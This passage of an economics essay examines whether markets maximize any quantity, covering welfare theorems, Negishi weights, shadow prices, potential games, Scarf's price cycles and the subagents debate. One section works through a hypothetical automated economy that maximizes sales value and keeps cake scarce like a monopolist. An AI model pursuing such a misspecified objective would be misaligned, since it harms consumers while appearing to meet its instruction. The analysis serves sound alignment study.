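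Buchanan and Vanberg thought that Kirzner was trying to hold two incompatible positions. *The meaning of market process* (Kirzner, 1992) quotes a draft in which they accused him of "subliminal teleology", a hidden belief that the market is moving toward some end. They also denied that anyone can be wrong about a future that does not exist until people make their choices.

Kirzner replied that people constantly try to choose well for the future and later find that they chose badly. If no one could be wrong about the future, it would make no sense to call an economic policy wise or foolish. This seems right for ordinary cases. A shopkeeper who orders 500 umbrellas before a dry summer has made a mistake, even if she had no way of knowing. The argument is less clearly right over longer periods. Whether an investor should have built a shoe factory instead of a bicycle factory twenty years ago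 depends on what other people would have chosen and invented if he had, and there may be no fact about that.

Kirzner's best example also uses bicycles and shoes. Suppose consumers badly want more shoes, but entrepreneurs misjudge demand and build bicycle factories. The bicycle makers run short of steel, and a dealer finds some and sells it to them at a profit. Without those factories, the steel might have been more useful for building a shoe factory. Now that the factories exist, the bicycle makers are the right people to have it. The earlier mistake changed what good coordination required, and the dealer still brought together a buyer and a seller who needed each other.

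A market of this kind resembles a marble that changes the shape of its bowl as it rolls. It moves downhill at each moment but has no fixed resting place. Kirzner accepts something close to this. He denies that an equilibrium itself pulls the market towards it, and says that entrepreneurs are attracted by the opportunity to profit from particular errors. He also grants that rapid change or frequent mistakes can overwhelm the tendency to coordinate. On his account, markets have regulated states, some of them short-lived, but no final state towards which they move. Even this may overstate how reliably markets correct errors. The economist Brian Loasby, whose criticism Kirzner discusses, pointed out that an entrepreneur can also profit by misleading customers, or by buying an asset in the hope of selling it to somebody who hopes to sell it for still more, and such profits do not show that anyone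 has corrected a mistake.

### Which of Buchanan's steps hold

Few economists would dispute that efficiency depends on what people want. But only some people, in some markets, don't know what they will choose until they trade. Cleo's change of mind is believable, but a man who has bought the same loaf every morning for ten years probably knows what he will do tomorrow, and his baker probably does too. Buchanan and Vanberg concede that many participants only react, in ways an observer can predict within limits, while insisting that anyone may choose creatively at any time. Still, the mere possibility that the man will start baking his own bread does not make his demand for bread indeterminate today.

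A fixed standard could instead be based on what people would want if they thought clearly, rather than on what they choose. *What should economists do now*, an essay on Buchanan's 1964 paper, argues that behavioural welfare economics now takes this approach, and that Buchanan had feared it would let planners set themselves up as judges of what people "truly" prefer. A planner might reconstruct people's preferences well, but if the planner has to decide what counts as thinking clearly, the standard is partly the planner's own.

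The claim that utility functions exist only after people choose is more problematic. Buchanan and Vanberg admit that the maximizing explanation of choice becomes empty if "what people maximize" just means "what they choose". But if choices were the only evidence of what people wanted, no outcome could ever be inefficient. After the three bargained trades, Cleo and Finn had both made up their minds, yet a further trade between them would still have made both better off. They may not have met. We can still use the values people form while trading to identify worthwhile trades they missed. So even if nobody could have identified the efficient allocation that morning, it does not follow that efficiency has no meaning apart from what the traders did.

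Buchanan argues that because traders do not know what they will choose until they choose it, even an all-knowing designer could not know. As it stands, this does not follow. Before her husband has opened the menu, a woman may know that he will order the fish. Buchanan needs the stronger claim that there is not yet anything to know. He says that denying this would rule out free will, but many philosophers would disagree, since they think a choice can be free even if someone could have predicted it. If the designer merely lacks the information, the argument reduces to Hayek's point about the limits of planners.

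If Buchanan is right about free will, a designer cannot aim at the particular allocation that will turn out to be efficient, just as the judges of a poetry prize cannot aim at a particular poem. But the designer can still choose rules that make it likely that few worthwhile trades will go unmade. A person can aim at efficiency in this more abstract sense, as some theorists of business ethics do when they treat it as the purpose of markets.

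Experimenters who run laboratory markets fix each trader's values in advance, so they can measure what share of the possible gains the traders realize. Buchanan could reply that real markets are not like that, and he would be right about many of them. But he would be conceding that efficiency can be defined independently of the trading wherever values are settled first. Real markets vary in how closely they meet that condition. An auction of wheat to millers who already have orders to fill probably comes close, while the market for a kind of product that nobody has yet imagined cannot meet it at all.

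Kirzner also questioned why Buchanan and Vanberg should prefer markets to planning. If there is no independent standard of success, he asked, why welcome a system that encourages people to be creative, when they may create a disaster? Their 2002 paper suggests an answer. They want a framework of rules that leaves people free to experiment but selects for solutions that "we consider desirable", so that the process serves the interests of those who live under it. Serving those interests is a purpose that people assign to the market, and it is almost as abstract as Hayek's. The answer is also hard to reconcile with their claim that no scale of value exists independently of choice. If people can tell that a set of rules serves their interests badly, they have some standard for judging the results, even if it is too vague to rank every outcome.

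## The quantity that a competitive equilibrium maximizes

Buchanan's objection is weakest when people know what they want before they start to trade. Economists have proved that in that case a competitive equilibrium does maximize a quantity, though which quantity depends on who owns what.

In 1854, the economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen, who emphasized utility, argued that markets bring about the social optimum. HET Website's *The Paretian System* describes how Léon Walras criticized him for this, and how Wilhelm Launhardt then accused Walras of making a similar mistake by suggesting that competitive equilibrium maximizes people's total utility.

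### The first welfare theorem

Economists now usually start from a theorem about Pareto efficiency rather than total utility. According to *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if all individuals and firms are selfish price takers. Selfish here means that individuals care only about their own consumption and firms only about their own profits. There must also be no externalities and no public goods, such as lighthouses, which people can use without paying. Finally, whatever someone has, they must prefer some slightly different collection of goods.

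The proof is short if we leave out production. Suppose that another way of sharing out the goods would make Ada better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ada's new share must cost more than she could spend, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as they could spend, or they could have afforded something slightly better than what they chose. Together, the new shares cost more than everyone's combined budget. But that budget equals the value of all the goods people own, so the new arrangement would need more goods than exist.

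Each step relies on somebody choosing the best they can afford, and nobody has to care whether the whole allocation is efficient. The result is not trivial. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics remarks that if people threw darts to decide who makes and consumes what, their chance of hitting an efficient arrangement would be zero.

Even so, there are usually many efficient arrangements. Suppose Gwen and Hugo have a kilo of cheese and a litre of wine between them. Each has the utility function ln x + ln y, where x is the person's cheese in kilos and y is their wine in litres, so an extra slice of cheese matters less to someone who already has a lot. If Gwen had three quarters of the cheese and one quarter of the wine, and Hugo had the rest, both would be better off with half of each. But any allocation that gives Gwen the same share of the cheese as of the wine is efficient, whether that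 share is a half, nine tenths or everything.

The first welfare theorem doesn't determine which of these allocations a market will reach, or which is best. Under the stricter assumptions of the second welfare theorem, a government could reach almost any of them by transferring wealth between people and then letting them trade.

### Negishi's weights

In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) showed that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. Negishi assumed that utility rises with consumption, that marginal utility, roughly speaking, never rises with consumption, that producers do not become more efficient as they grow, and that everyone starts with some of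 every good.

Suppose that Gwen starts with all the wine and half the cheese, and Hugo with the other half of the cheese. (Hugo has no wine, but Negishi needed that last assumption only to ensure that everyone has an income.) The equilibrium prices are equal, say $2 a kilo and $2 a litre, so Gwen's goods are worth $3 and Hugo's $1. People with this utility function spend half their budget on each good. Gwen therefore wants three quarters of each good and Hugo wants a quarter of each, so demand equals supply. Gwen trades a quarter of a litre of wine for a quarter of a kilo of Hugo's cheese.

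The marginal utility of cheese is 1/x per kilo, which is 4/3 for Gwen and 4 for Hugo. A dollar buys half a kilo, so the marginal utility of income is 2/3 for Gwen and 2 for Hugo. The inverses are 3/2 and 1/2, a ratio of 3 to 1. The table compares three of the efficient allocations. The totals are negative because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the best in each column is the one nearest zero.

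| Share of both goods | Gwen's utility counts three times | Equal weights | Hugo's utility counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen ¾, Hugo ¼ | −4.50 | −3.35 | −8.89 |
| Gwen ½, Hugo ½ | −5.55 | −2.77 | −5.55 |
| Gwen ¼, Hugo ¾ | −8.89 | −3.35 | −4.50 |

The market reaches the allocation in the first row, which is best only if Gwen's utility counts for more than Hugo's. Unweighted total utility would be highest if each had half, so Gossen's claim fails here. If Gwen and Hugo swap what they own before they trade, but keep the same tastes, the market reaches the third row instead, and the sum it maximizes gives Hugo three times Gwen's weight.

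Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls Negishi's sum "the market's social welfare function" and complains that it gives most weight to the people with the least need. The complaint is fair if the two utility functions measure well-being on the same scale, which Negishi's theorem doesn't require. If we multiply Gwen's function by three, she makes the same choices, her marginal utility of income rises to 2, and the two weights become equal. An economist who thinks we cannot compare one person's utility with another's can therefore use the weights without concluding that the market favours Gwen.

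The weights also depend on what people own, not just on their tastes. To prove that an equilibrium exists, Negishi adjusted the weights until everyone's budget balanced. If we start by giving Gwen and Hugo equal weights, each gets half of both goods, which costs $2 at the corresponding prices. But Gwen owns $3 worth of goods and Hugo only $1 worth, so we have to raise her weight and lower his until the ratio is 3 to 1.

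The total gain in the ticket market fits the same pattern. Adding up gains in dollars treats a dollar as worth the same to Cleo as to Ada. If it is, everyone has the same marginal utility of income, so the weights are equal and the weighted sum rises and falls with the total dollars gained.

Climate economists have put Negishi's sum to a more controversial use. As *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains, William Nordhaus and Zili Yang chose the weights in their 1996 model so that extra consumption has the same weighted value in every region in each period. Transfers from rich regions to poor ones therefore cannot raise the total. Similarly, if Gwen gives Hugo a sliver of cheese, he gains utility at a rate of 4 per kilo and she loses it at a rate of 4/3, but her loss counts three times, so the two cancel. The sum is convenient for calculating what markets would do without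 redistribution, but a government that used it to guide policy would be treating the existing distribution of wealth as part of its goal.

### Bread, cake and the value of an hour

Smith claimed that merchants maximize society's annual revenue, which is easier to measure than weighted utility. At fixed prices he was nearly right, because when every firm has chosen its most profitable plan, no other combination of their plans can have a higher total profit. But prices depend on what people can afford, so The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics warns that an increase in the value of total output may not mean that people are better off.

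The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich studied problems of this kind in a 1939 booklet on planning production. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans's Nobel lecture (1975), credits him with showing that the best plan comes with a set of prices for everything used in it. Kantorovich first called these prices "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations". Western economists rediscovered much of the theory before his booklet reached them, and they call these prices shadow prices.

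Suppose a bakery has 10 hours of labour. A loaf of bread takes one hour and sells for $2, and a cake takes two hours and sells for $5. Ten loaves would bring in $20 and five cakes $25, so the bakery should make only cakes. One more hour would produce half a cake, so the shadow price of an hour is $2.50. At that wage, a cake would break even and a loaf would lose 50 cents.

We can also find the $2.50 without first working out the best plan, because it is the lowest hourly wage at which neither product makes a profit. Bread stops making a profit at a wage of $2, and cake at $2.50. At $2.50 an hour, the wage bill for all 10 hours is $25, exactly the value of the five cakes. At any wage that rules out profits, the bakery's output cannot be worth more than its labour costs, so the wage bill for all 10 hours is a ceiling on the value of output. Finding the lowest such ceiling is called the dual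 of the original problem. When a ceiling equals the value of output that the bakery can achieve, we know that we have solved both problems.

Koopmans states the general conditions for a simple model of this kind. Every process in use makes zero profit, and no other available process would make a profit. No price is negative, and anything not in short supply has a price of zero. For instance, if the bakery's oven holds 20 cakes and the baker makes five, more oven space is worth nothing to the baker.

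The same pairing appears in much larger models. In *Spatial Price Formation in Transport Networks*, Weber and Piraveenan (2026) model a region where producers and consumers live in different places and moving goods costs money. For any set of prices at which no one can profit by carrying goods between places, they add what consumers would gain from their purchases to the most that producers could earn. This sum is an upper limit on the net benefit of any possible pattern of shipments, and the equilibrium prices minimize it.

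Negishi's sum also has a dual, as *The Economy's Potential* (2022) and *Yquilibrium* (2023) show. If Gwen's budget stays at $3 and Hugo's at $1, but cheese costs $1 and wine costs $3, they can afford a weighted utility of −3.35, which is better than the −4.50 they reach in equilibrium. But together they would want two kilos of cheese, and there is only one. Among prices that add up to $4, the weighted utility they can afford is lowest when each good costs $2. It is then −4.50, and there is enough of both goods for them to buy what they want.

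This makes it harder to treat the quantity that an equilibrium maximizes as the market's aim. The equilibrium that maximizes the weighted utility Gwen and Hugo can actually have also minimizes the weighted utility their budgets would allow. The mathematics gives no more reason to call the first quantity the market's end than the second, and few people would say that a market aims to minimize what its customers can afford.

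We can't tell from the solution whether anybody was trying to find it. Koopmans observes that perfect competition and perfect planning would both allocate resources efficiently, although neither occurs in reality. If the bakery makes five cakes and no bread, a manager may have calculated that plan, or rival bakers may have bid up the wage until nobody could afford to make bread.

### An economy without human labour

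The computer scientist McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies Kantorovich's theorem to an economy in which machines do all the work, including management. He takes the economy's purpose to be maximizing consumption weighted by market price, and compares shopping to a vote on what the machines should make. Shopping gives prices to the goods consumers buy, but not to intermediate goods such as engines, which the economy may use only to make other things. The theorem supplies the missing prices. No small change of plan would raise the value of consumption at current prices if, and only if, there are shadow prices for intermediate goods at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

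McAllester acknowledges that a plan can pass this test without being the best one, because a larger change might still improve it. He also writes that Kantorovich is generally credited with showing that the most efficient production comes from competing agents in a free market. The theorem alone does not establish that, since a plan calculated entirely by a single computer would satisfy the same conditions. Koopmans notes that Kantorovich wrote little about using prices to decentralize decisions. Prices alone may not be enough to guide separate firms. For example, at a wage of $2.50, a baker breaks even whether she makes no cakes, five or fifty, so she has no reason to stop at five based on the wage alone.

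McAllester leaves open when it is useful to view the dual of an optimization problem as a collection of agents. The bakery suggests part of an answer. Let b be the number of loaves, c the number of cakes and w the wage, and consider the quantity

2b + 5c + w(10 − b − 2c).

Suppose one AI agent chooses b and c to make this as large as possible, which amounts to maximizing profit. Another chooses w to make it as small as possible. If the baking agent plans to use more than 10 hours, the bracket is negative and the wage agent raises the wage. If it plans to use fewer, the wage agent lowers it. Neither has a reason to change its choice when c is 5, b is 0 and w is $2.50. Together they have then maximized the value of what 10 hours can produce, which is not the objective of either. (They may not find this point by simple trial and error, since they could keep overshooting it.)

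Calling the wage-setter an agent is useful because it can set the wage without knowing any recipes, using only the number of hours the baker wants and the number available. If one program had all the figures and solved the problem in a single step, its solution would include the same $2.50 wage, but calling the wage an agent would not help explain how the program worked. In both cases, the value of output is an assigned purpose, because somebody wrote that objective for the agents or the program.

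That objective may be difficult to specify safely. McAllester expects an automated economy to improve its plan in small steps, measuring prices again as it goes, and warns that this process may have alignment vulnerabilities, meaning ways it could diverge from what people want. He does not describe any in detail, but a simple example shows how one could arise. Suppose an economy can make either five cakes or three cakes and four loaves of bread. Bread always sells for $2. One cake would sell for $13, and each additional cake lowers the price of all of them by $2, so three sell for $9 each and five sell for $5 each. A system that maximized the total value of sales would make three cakes and four loaves, for $35, instead of five cakes, for $25. Yet consumers would pay $7 for a fourth cake and $5 for a fifth, or $12 in total, and only $8 for the four loaves they would get instead. The system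 would be keeping cake scarce to raise its price, as a monopolist would.

McAllester's own condition avoids this error because it values each small change at current prices and ignores its effect on those prices. At three cakes, another cake counts as a gain of $9 and the two loaves it replaces count as a loss of $4, so cake production keeps rising. But both procedures fit the description "maximize consumption weighted by price". Anyone who gave an AI system that instruction in words would have to make sure it followed the right procedure.

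Rich people also have more votes. McAllester sets this problem aside in his model, though he suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. An equal income would give Gwen and Hugo equal weights in Negishi's sum, since they have the same tastes. But someone who needs expensive medicine may get far more from an extra dollar than a healthy person with the same income, and would therefore have a smaller weight. McAllester lists differences in health as a separate difficulty. There is also the question of who would own the machines and so receive whatever income they earn.

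### What a maximand licenses one to say

In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) said that he had long tried to understand what Smith's invisible hand "is supposed to be maximizing". He also warned about such questions. Like the soap bubble, a falling apple minimizes something, a certain integral along its path, but nobody concludes that the apple has deliberated.

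Samuelson nevertheless thought such descriptions were worth having. In his example, a firm that maximizes profit buys 99 different inputs. If it buys more caviar whenever fertilizer becomes more expensive, it must also buy more fertilizer whenever caviar becomes more expensive. We can predict this without having seen the price of caviar change. Similarly, knowing what the bakery maximizes lets us predict that it will ignore small increases in the price of bread and switch to bread once the price passes $2.50.

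Such predictions are harder to make about a market of many people, because a change in prices also changes who is rich. Samuelson (1955) pointed out in *Linear Programming and Economic Theory* that a market's total demand may not be consistent in the way that one person's choices are. He added that it would be consistent if society always redistributed incomes to maximize some measure of social welfare, and that such a society would act like a single individual. The maximand would stay the same from day to day, but only because the people redistributing incomes kept it the same.

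If the economist's assumptions hold, the market for cheese and wine behaves as if someone were maximizing a sum in which Gwen's utility counts three times. We can use this to calculate prices or to show that no mutually beneficial trade remains, but we can't infer that the sum is worth maximizing or that the market is trying to maximize it. When Gwen and Hugo swapped their goods, the new equilibrium maximized a different sum. An agent whose goal was to maximize the original sum would have tried to get the cheese and wine back to Gwen.

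A defender might reply that the market's goal is to maximize whichever sum has the weights that Negishi's formula assigns, not to favour Gwen. That goal stays the same after the swap, but the formula takes its weights from the equilibrium, so the goal amounts to reaching whatever equilibrium the market reaches. Efficiency is a better candidate, since we can check whether an allocation is efficient without knowing how people arrived at it, and the market reaches an efficient allocation whoever starts with the wine. But it does so because Gwen and Hugo each keep trading for as long as they can gain by it, and they would do the same if nothing in the market represented efficiency.

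## When the maximand is unwanted or does not exist

Gwen and Hugo want cheese and wine, so somebody might care about a weighted sum of their utilities. But people who each pursue their own interest can also optimize a quantity that nobody has reason to care about. Traffic is the simplest case. Drivers do not trade with one another, so a road isn't a market, but some markets have the same structure.

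### Pigou's two roads

*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) starts from an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead from a suburb into town. The bypass always takes an hour. The bridge takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it, so it is never slower than the bypass, and it is faster unless everyone takes it. Every driver therefore takes the bridge, and everyone's journey lasts an hour.

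If half of the drivers took the bypass instead, their journeys would still last an hour, but the other half would cross the bridge in 30 minutes, so some drivers would gain and none would lose. When a fraction x of the drivers takes the bridge, they spend x hours each and the rest spend one hour each, so the average journey lasts x² + 1 − x hours. This average is at its minimum when x is 1/2 and at its maximum when x is 1.

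The drivers nevertheless minimize something, namely x²/2 + 1 − x. This quantity is the potential.

| Share of drivers on the bridge | Average journey in hours | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Three quarters | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Suppose there are 60 drivers. The bridge takes one minute for each driver who uses it, and the other road always takes 60 minutes. If 30 drivers are on each and one switches to the bridge, her journey drops from 60 minutes to 31. She also adds a minute to the journeys of the 30 drivers already on the bridge, so total travel time rises by a minute, but she has no reason to take that into account.

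The potential is the sum of the journey times that drivers would face on joining the bridge one at a time (1 + 2 + 3 and so on), plus 60 for each driver on the bypass. When a driver changes roads, the potential changes by the same amount as her own journey time. It therefore falls whenever a driver switches to save time, and once no switch can lower it, nobody can save time by switching.

Economists call a situation a game if what each participant gets depends on what the others do. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition of a potential game as one with a potential function, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a participant's own gain or cost whenever that participant alone changes their choice. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten had already found such a function for whole road networks in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955). *A Retrospective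 on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) quotes a remark by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten that similar results in mechanics had sometimes led to "some speculation about nature's grand design".

Nothing about Pigou's roads suggests a design. Drivers don't need to know about the potential, and it doesn't measure the time anyone spends, since its minimum is half an hour per driver although everyone travels for an hour. The same would happen if an AI agent in each car chose the route, as long as each agent's objective was to get its own passenger into town as soon as possible. Together, the agents would minimize a quantity that appears in none of their objectives. This quantity is a maximand in the full sense. The outcome is also a regulated state, because if an accident diverts drivers to the bypass, they have reason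 to return once the bridge is clear.

Braess's paradox, which Roughgarden also describes, shows how little the potential reflects anyone's interests. Two routes lead into town. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it. The drivers divide equally, and each journey takes an hour and a half. The council then builds a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both variable stretches and avoid both hour-long ones. Everyone does so, and each journey now takes two hours. Nobody can do better by going back, because the old routes now take two hours as well. The potential has fallen from 1.25 to 1, so traffic has improved by that measure, but everyone's journey takes half an hour longer.

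How far the potential departs from what people want depends on how quickly congestion builds up. If every road's journey time rises linearly with traffic, selfish driving makes the total travel time at most a third longer than necessary. But suppose the bridge takes x¹⁰ hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, so it stays fast until most of them are on it and then slows sharply. Drivers choosing for themselves would all take the bridge and spend an hour on it. If about a fifth took the hour-long bypass instead, the rest would cross in five and a half minutes and the average journey would take 17 minutes.

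A toll can close the gap if it charges each driver on the original bridge for the full delay they cause others, which adds up to half an hour when half the drivers use the bridge. The drivers then minimize total travel time, though only the people who set the toll care about the total.

### Markets with a potential function

*What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) shows that, under certain conditions, a market with only a few sellers also behaves as if somebody were maximizing a "fictitious" objective. Suppose two people own mineral springs and can bottle the water at no cost. Each crate sells for $12 minus $1 for every crate the two bring to market in total. In equilibrium each brings four crates, the price is $4 and each earns $16. An owner who brought three or five crates instead would earn $15 if the other still brought four.

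The owners would earn the most together if they sold six crates, for $36 instead of $32. If crates are divisible, the total gain to owners and customers is largest at 12 crates, when the water is free. It is then $72, compared with $64 in equilibrium. The eight crates they actually sell maximize something else, the total gain minus half the square of each owner's output, which is 64 − 8 − 8, or 48. If one owner brings a fifth crate, this number falls by 1, to 47, and her own earnings also fall by $1.

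With 100 springs instead of two, the total gain is $71.99 and the deduction is only 71 cents. In a large competitive market, the potential is therefore almost the same as the total gain, which people have a reason to want. The mathematics works equally well with few sellers, but neither the owners nor their customers would choose to maximize the potential. Slade also shows that equilibria which do not maximize the fictitious objective are generally unstable, so where such an objective exists, it helps to predict where the market will settle.

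The springs have a potential function because an extra crate from one owner reduces the other's reward for bringing more, and the reduction is the same whichever owner brings the crate. Homes that share a power cable may satisfy a similar condition if each car that charges slows the others equally. Many situations do not satisfy such a condition. Boyce and colleagues explain that the method of Beckmann and his co-authors requires the effects of traffic on different roads to be symmetric. If traffic on the high street delays the bridge more than traffic on the bridge delays the high street, an equilibrium may still exist, but in general it will not be the solution to any single objective.

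Sometimes there is not even an equilibrium. Suppose a fashion house wants its coats to be a different colour from a cheap imitator's, and the imitator wants them to match. Both start with red. The house changes to blue, the imitator follows, the house changes back to red, and the imitator follows again. Each move benefits the firm that makes it, but after four moves both are back where they began. No quantity can therefore rise with every move, because it would have to end at the value it started from.

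### Demand that no single consumer would have

Large competitive markets avoid these strategic problems because each trader takes prices as given. But the traders' total demand may still be inconsistent, as Samuelson noted.

Suppose Gwen now owns 15 litres of wine and Hugo 15 kilos of cheese. Gwen wants two litres of wine with every kilo of cheese, and Hugo wants two kilos of cheese with every litre of wine. Each buys as many of these sets as they can afford.

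| | Wine $1, cheese $1 | Wine $2, cheese $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gwen's income | $15 | $30 |
| Hugo's income | $15 | $15 |
| Gwen wants | 10 litres, 5 kilos | 12 litres, 6 kilos |
| Hugo wants | 5 litres, 10 kilos | 3.75 litres, 7.5 kilos |
| Total | 15 litres, 15 kilos | 15.75 litres, 13.5 kilos |

When wine becomes more expensive, Gwen and Hugo together want more of it, because Gwen is then richer and she is the one who likes wine. Although each of them is consistent, a single consumer who made their combined choices would be contradicting herself. When both goods cost $1, she would choose 15 litres and 15 kilos over another combination that costs 75 cents less. When wine costs $2, the two combinations cost the same, and she would choose the other one.

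Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such behaviour can be almost arbitrarily strange. Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount that exists. In a competitive market where people trade what they own, excess demand normally has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price has no effect. Its total value is zero, because people spend exactly what their own goods are worth.

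In Debreu's version, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some economy with no more consumers than goods, except at prices where some good is nearly free. Each consumer has consistent preferences, always wants more, and prefers a mixture of two equally good baskets to either one. The rationality of individuals therefore places almost no restrictions on market demand.

The theorem lets the theorist choose everyone's tastes and possessions, so it does not show that real markets behave strangely. A market behaves like one consumer if, for example, everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, because moving money between people then has no effect on total demand. Gwen and Hugo met this condition with their earlier tastes, since each spent half of any extra dollar on cheese and half on wine. But the condition is very strong, and competition does not ensure it.

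This is compatible with Negishi's result that an equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, because the weights can change with prices. If we measure Gwen's and Hugo's utilities by the logarithm of the number of sets each has, each person's weight is proportional to their income. The weights are equal when both goods cost $1, but Gwen's is twice Hugo's when wine costs $2. In each column of the table, the pair choose the best combination they can afford by that column's weights. They seem to contradict themselves because the weights differ between the columns.

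Samuelson's suggestion about redistribution also works here. If someone took $7.50 from Gwen and gave it to Hugo when the price of wine rose to $2, their weights would stay equal. Their total demand for wine would then fall to about 14.6 litres, as we would expect of one sensible consumer. Without someone to make such transfers, a weighted sum still describes each equilibrium separately, but the weights can change between equilibria, so the sum is not a single preference that holds across them.

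### Prices that circle

Gwen and Hugo's market also fails to regulate itself. Its only equilibrium is at equal prices, and that equilibrium is unstable. If wine becomes slightly more expensive than cheese, the two of them want more wine than there is, which drives its price up further.

In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf published an example in which prices keep moving within bounds and never settle. A baker has a loaf and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. A cheesemaker has a cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine. A winemaker has a bottle and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. If all three goods have the same price, each person sells half of what they own, and demand equals supply.

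Suppose instead that the loaf costs $2 and the other goods $1 each. The baker can afford two thirds of a loaf and two thirds of a cheese. The cheesemaker can afford half a cheese and half a bottle of wine, and the winemaker a third of a bottle and a third of a loaf. Together they want exactly one loaf, so the price of bread stays high. They want 7/6 of a cheese but only 5/6 of a bottle, so cheese becomes more expensive and wine cheaper. That makes the cheesemaker richer, and he spends part of the extra money on wine, whose price later rises too.

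Scarf assumed that each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, and that nobody trades until prices reach equilibrium. Two quantities then never change: the product of the three prices, which is 2 here, and the sum of their squares, which is 6. At equilibrium the three prices would be equal. If their squares added up to 6, each price would be about $1.41 and their product would be about 2.8 instead of 2. The prices therefore never reach equilibrium and circle around it forever.

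Scarf's model assumes that traders wait for the right prices, which real traders don't do. In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues tested whether the cycle depends on Scarf's assumptions. They gave people in a laboratory incentives similar to those in the model and let them trade in double auctions, where buyers post bids and sellers post asks. Average prices still moved around the equilibrium in the direction that the model predicted.

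Like any other competitive equilibrium, Scarf's is Pareto efficient and maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. But a market that never reaches it does not maximize that sum, and a market that started there would not return after a disturbance. So proving that an equilibrium has a maximand does not show that a market pursues that maximand, even in the loose sense in which a marble pursues the bottom of its bowl.

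### The representative individual

Many economists have modelled a whole economy as if it contained one consumer who maximizes one utility function. Alan Kirman attacked this practice in his 1992 article *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* He argued that economic theory gives no reason to expect a group of maximizers to act like one maximizer. Even if a group does so today, its imaginary representative may respond to a new tax differently from the real people, because the tax will change their incomes by different amounts.

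Kirman's most striking objection is that the representative may predict everyone's total purchases correctly and still prefer one situation when every real person prefers another. Similarly, when the council built the shortcut, the potential improved but every driver was worse off. An economist who used the representative's utility to choose between policies could therefore recommend one that makes everybody worse off. Checking the model against data on prices and purchases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would fit equally well whether or not people shared the representative's preferences.

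### Can a market be consistent without a utility function?

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, reached a related conclusion by a different route: financial markets are the standard example of systems that are hard to exploit, yet in general they have no utility function. This was an objection to researchers who expect advanced AI systems to maximize utility functions, often on the grounds that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone will pay a cent to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum and a third to swap the plum for the apple. A dealer can collect three cents, leave them with the apple they started with, and repeat the trades. From cases like this, the researchers infer that a system nobody can exploit in this way must have a utility function.

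He compared a market to a committee whose members each have a veto. Traders refuse any exchange that leaves them worse off, so every trade makes someone better off and harms none of the traders, and a series of trades cannot lead back to the starting arrangement. But if one arrangement is better for Gwen and another is better for Hugo, the committee has no preference between them and keeps whichever it already has.

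An outsider may not be able to tell which maximand, if any, a market has. Suppose a dealer offers five litres of wine for five kilos of cheese to a room that contains 15 of each. If Gwen owns everything in the room, she accepts, because she can then make ten of her sets instead of seven and a half. If Hugo owns everything, he refuses, because he could then make only five of his. The answer depends on who became rich earlier as well as on what is in the room. Wentworth adds, in the comments on *Why Subagents?*, that the market can carry out the same outside trade in many ways. If somebody offers $5,000 for five Apple shares, any combination of shareholders might supply them.

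Wentworth made a general claim about which trades a market accepts. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved a slightly different result, that demand can be inconsistent in some economies. A reader who had reviewed the economics literature commented that he could find no general proof of Wentworth's claim.

The main reply was Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Soares first pointed out that a market might have preferences about who holds which goods, even if it has none about the totals. Wentworth answered that it would still pass up certain gains. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

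Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. He thought they would cooperate even without side payments. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether they get an offer that gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, or an offer that does the reverse. Before the toss, both would agree to accept whichever offer comes.

This persuaded Wentworth. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) describes two people sharing a pizza. John gives pepperoni a utility of 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni.

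Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they agree in advance to waive both vetoes, John averages 2 and David 2.5. The agreement needs adjusting when one offer is more common than the other. If they start with anchovy four times out of five, waiving both vetoes every time would cut David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. But if John always waives his veto and David waives his only a quarter of the time, they eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Compared with keeping both vetoes, this raises David's average from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

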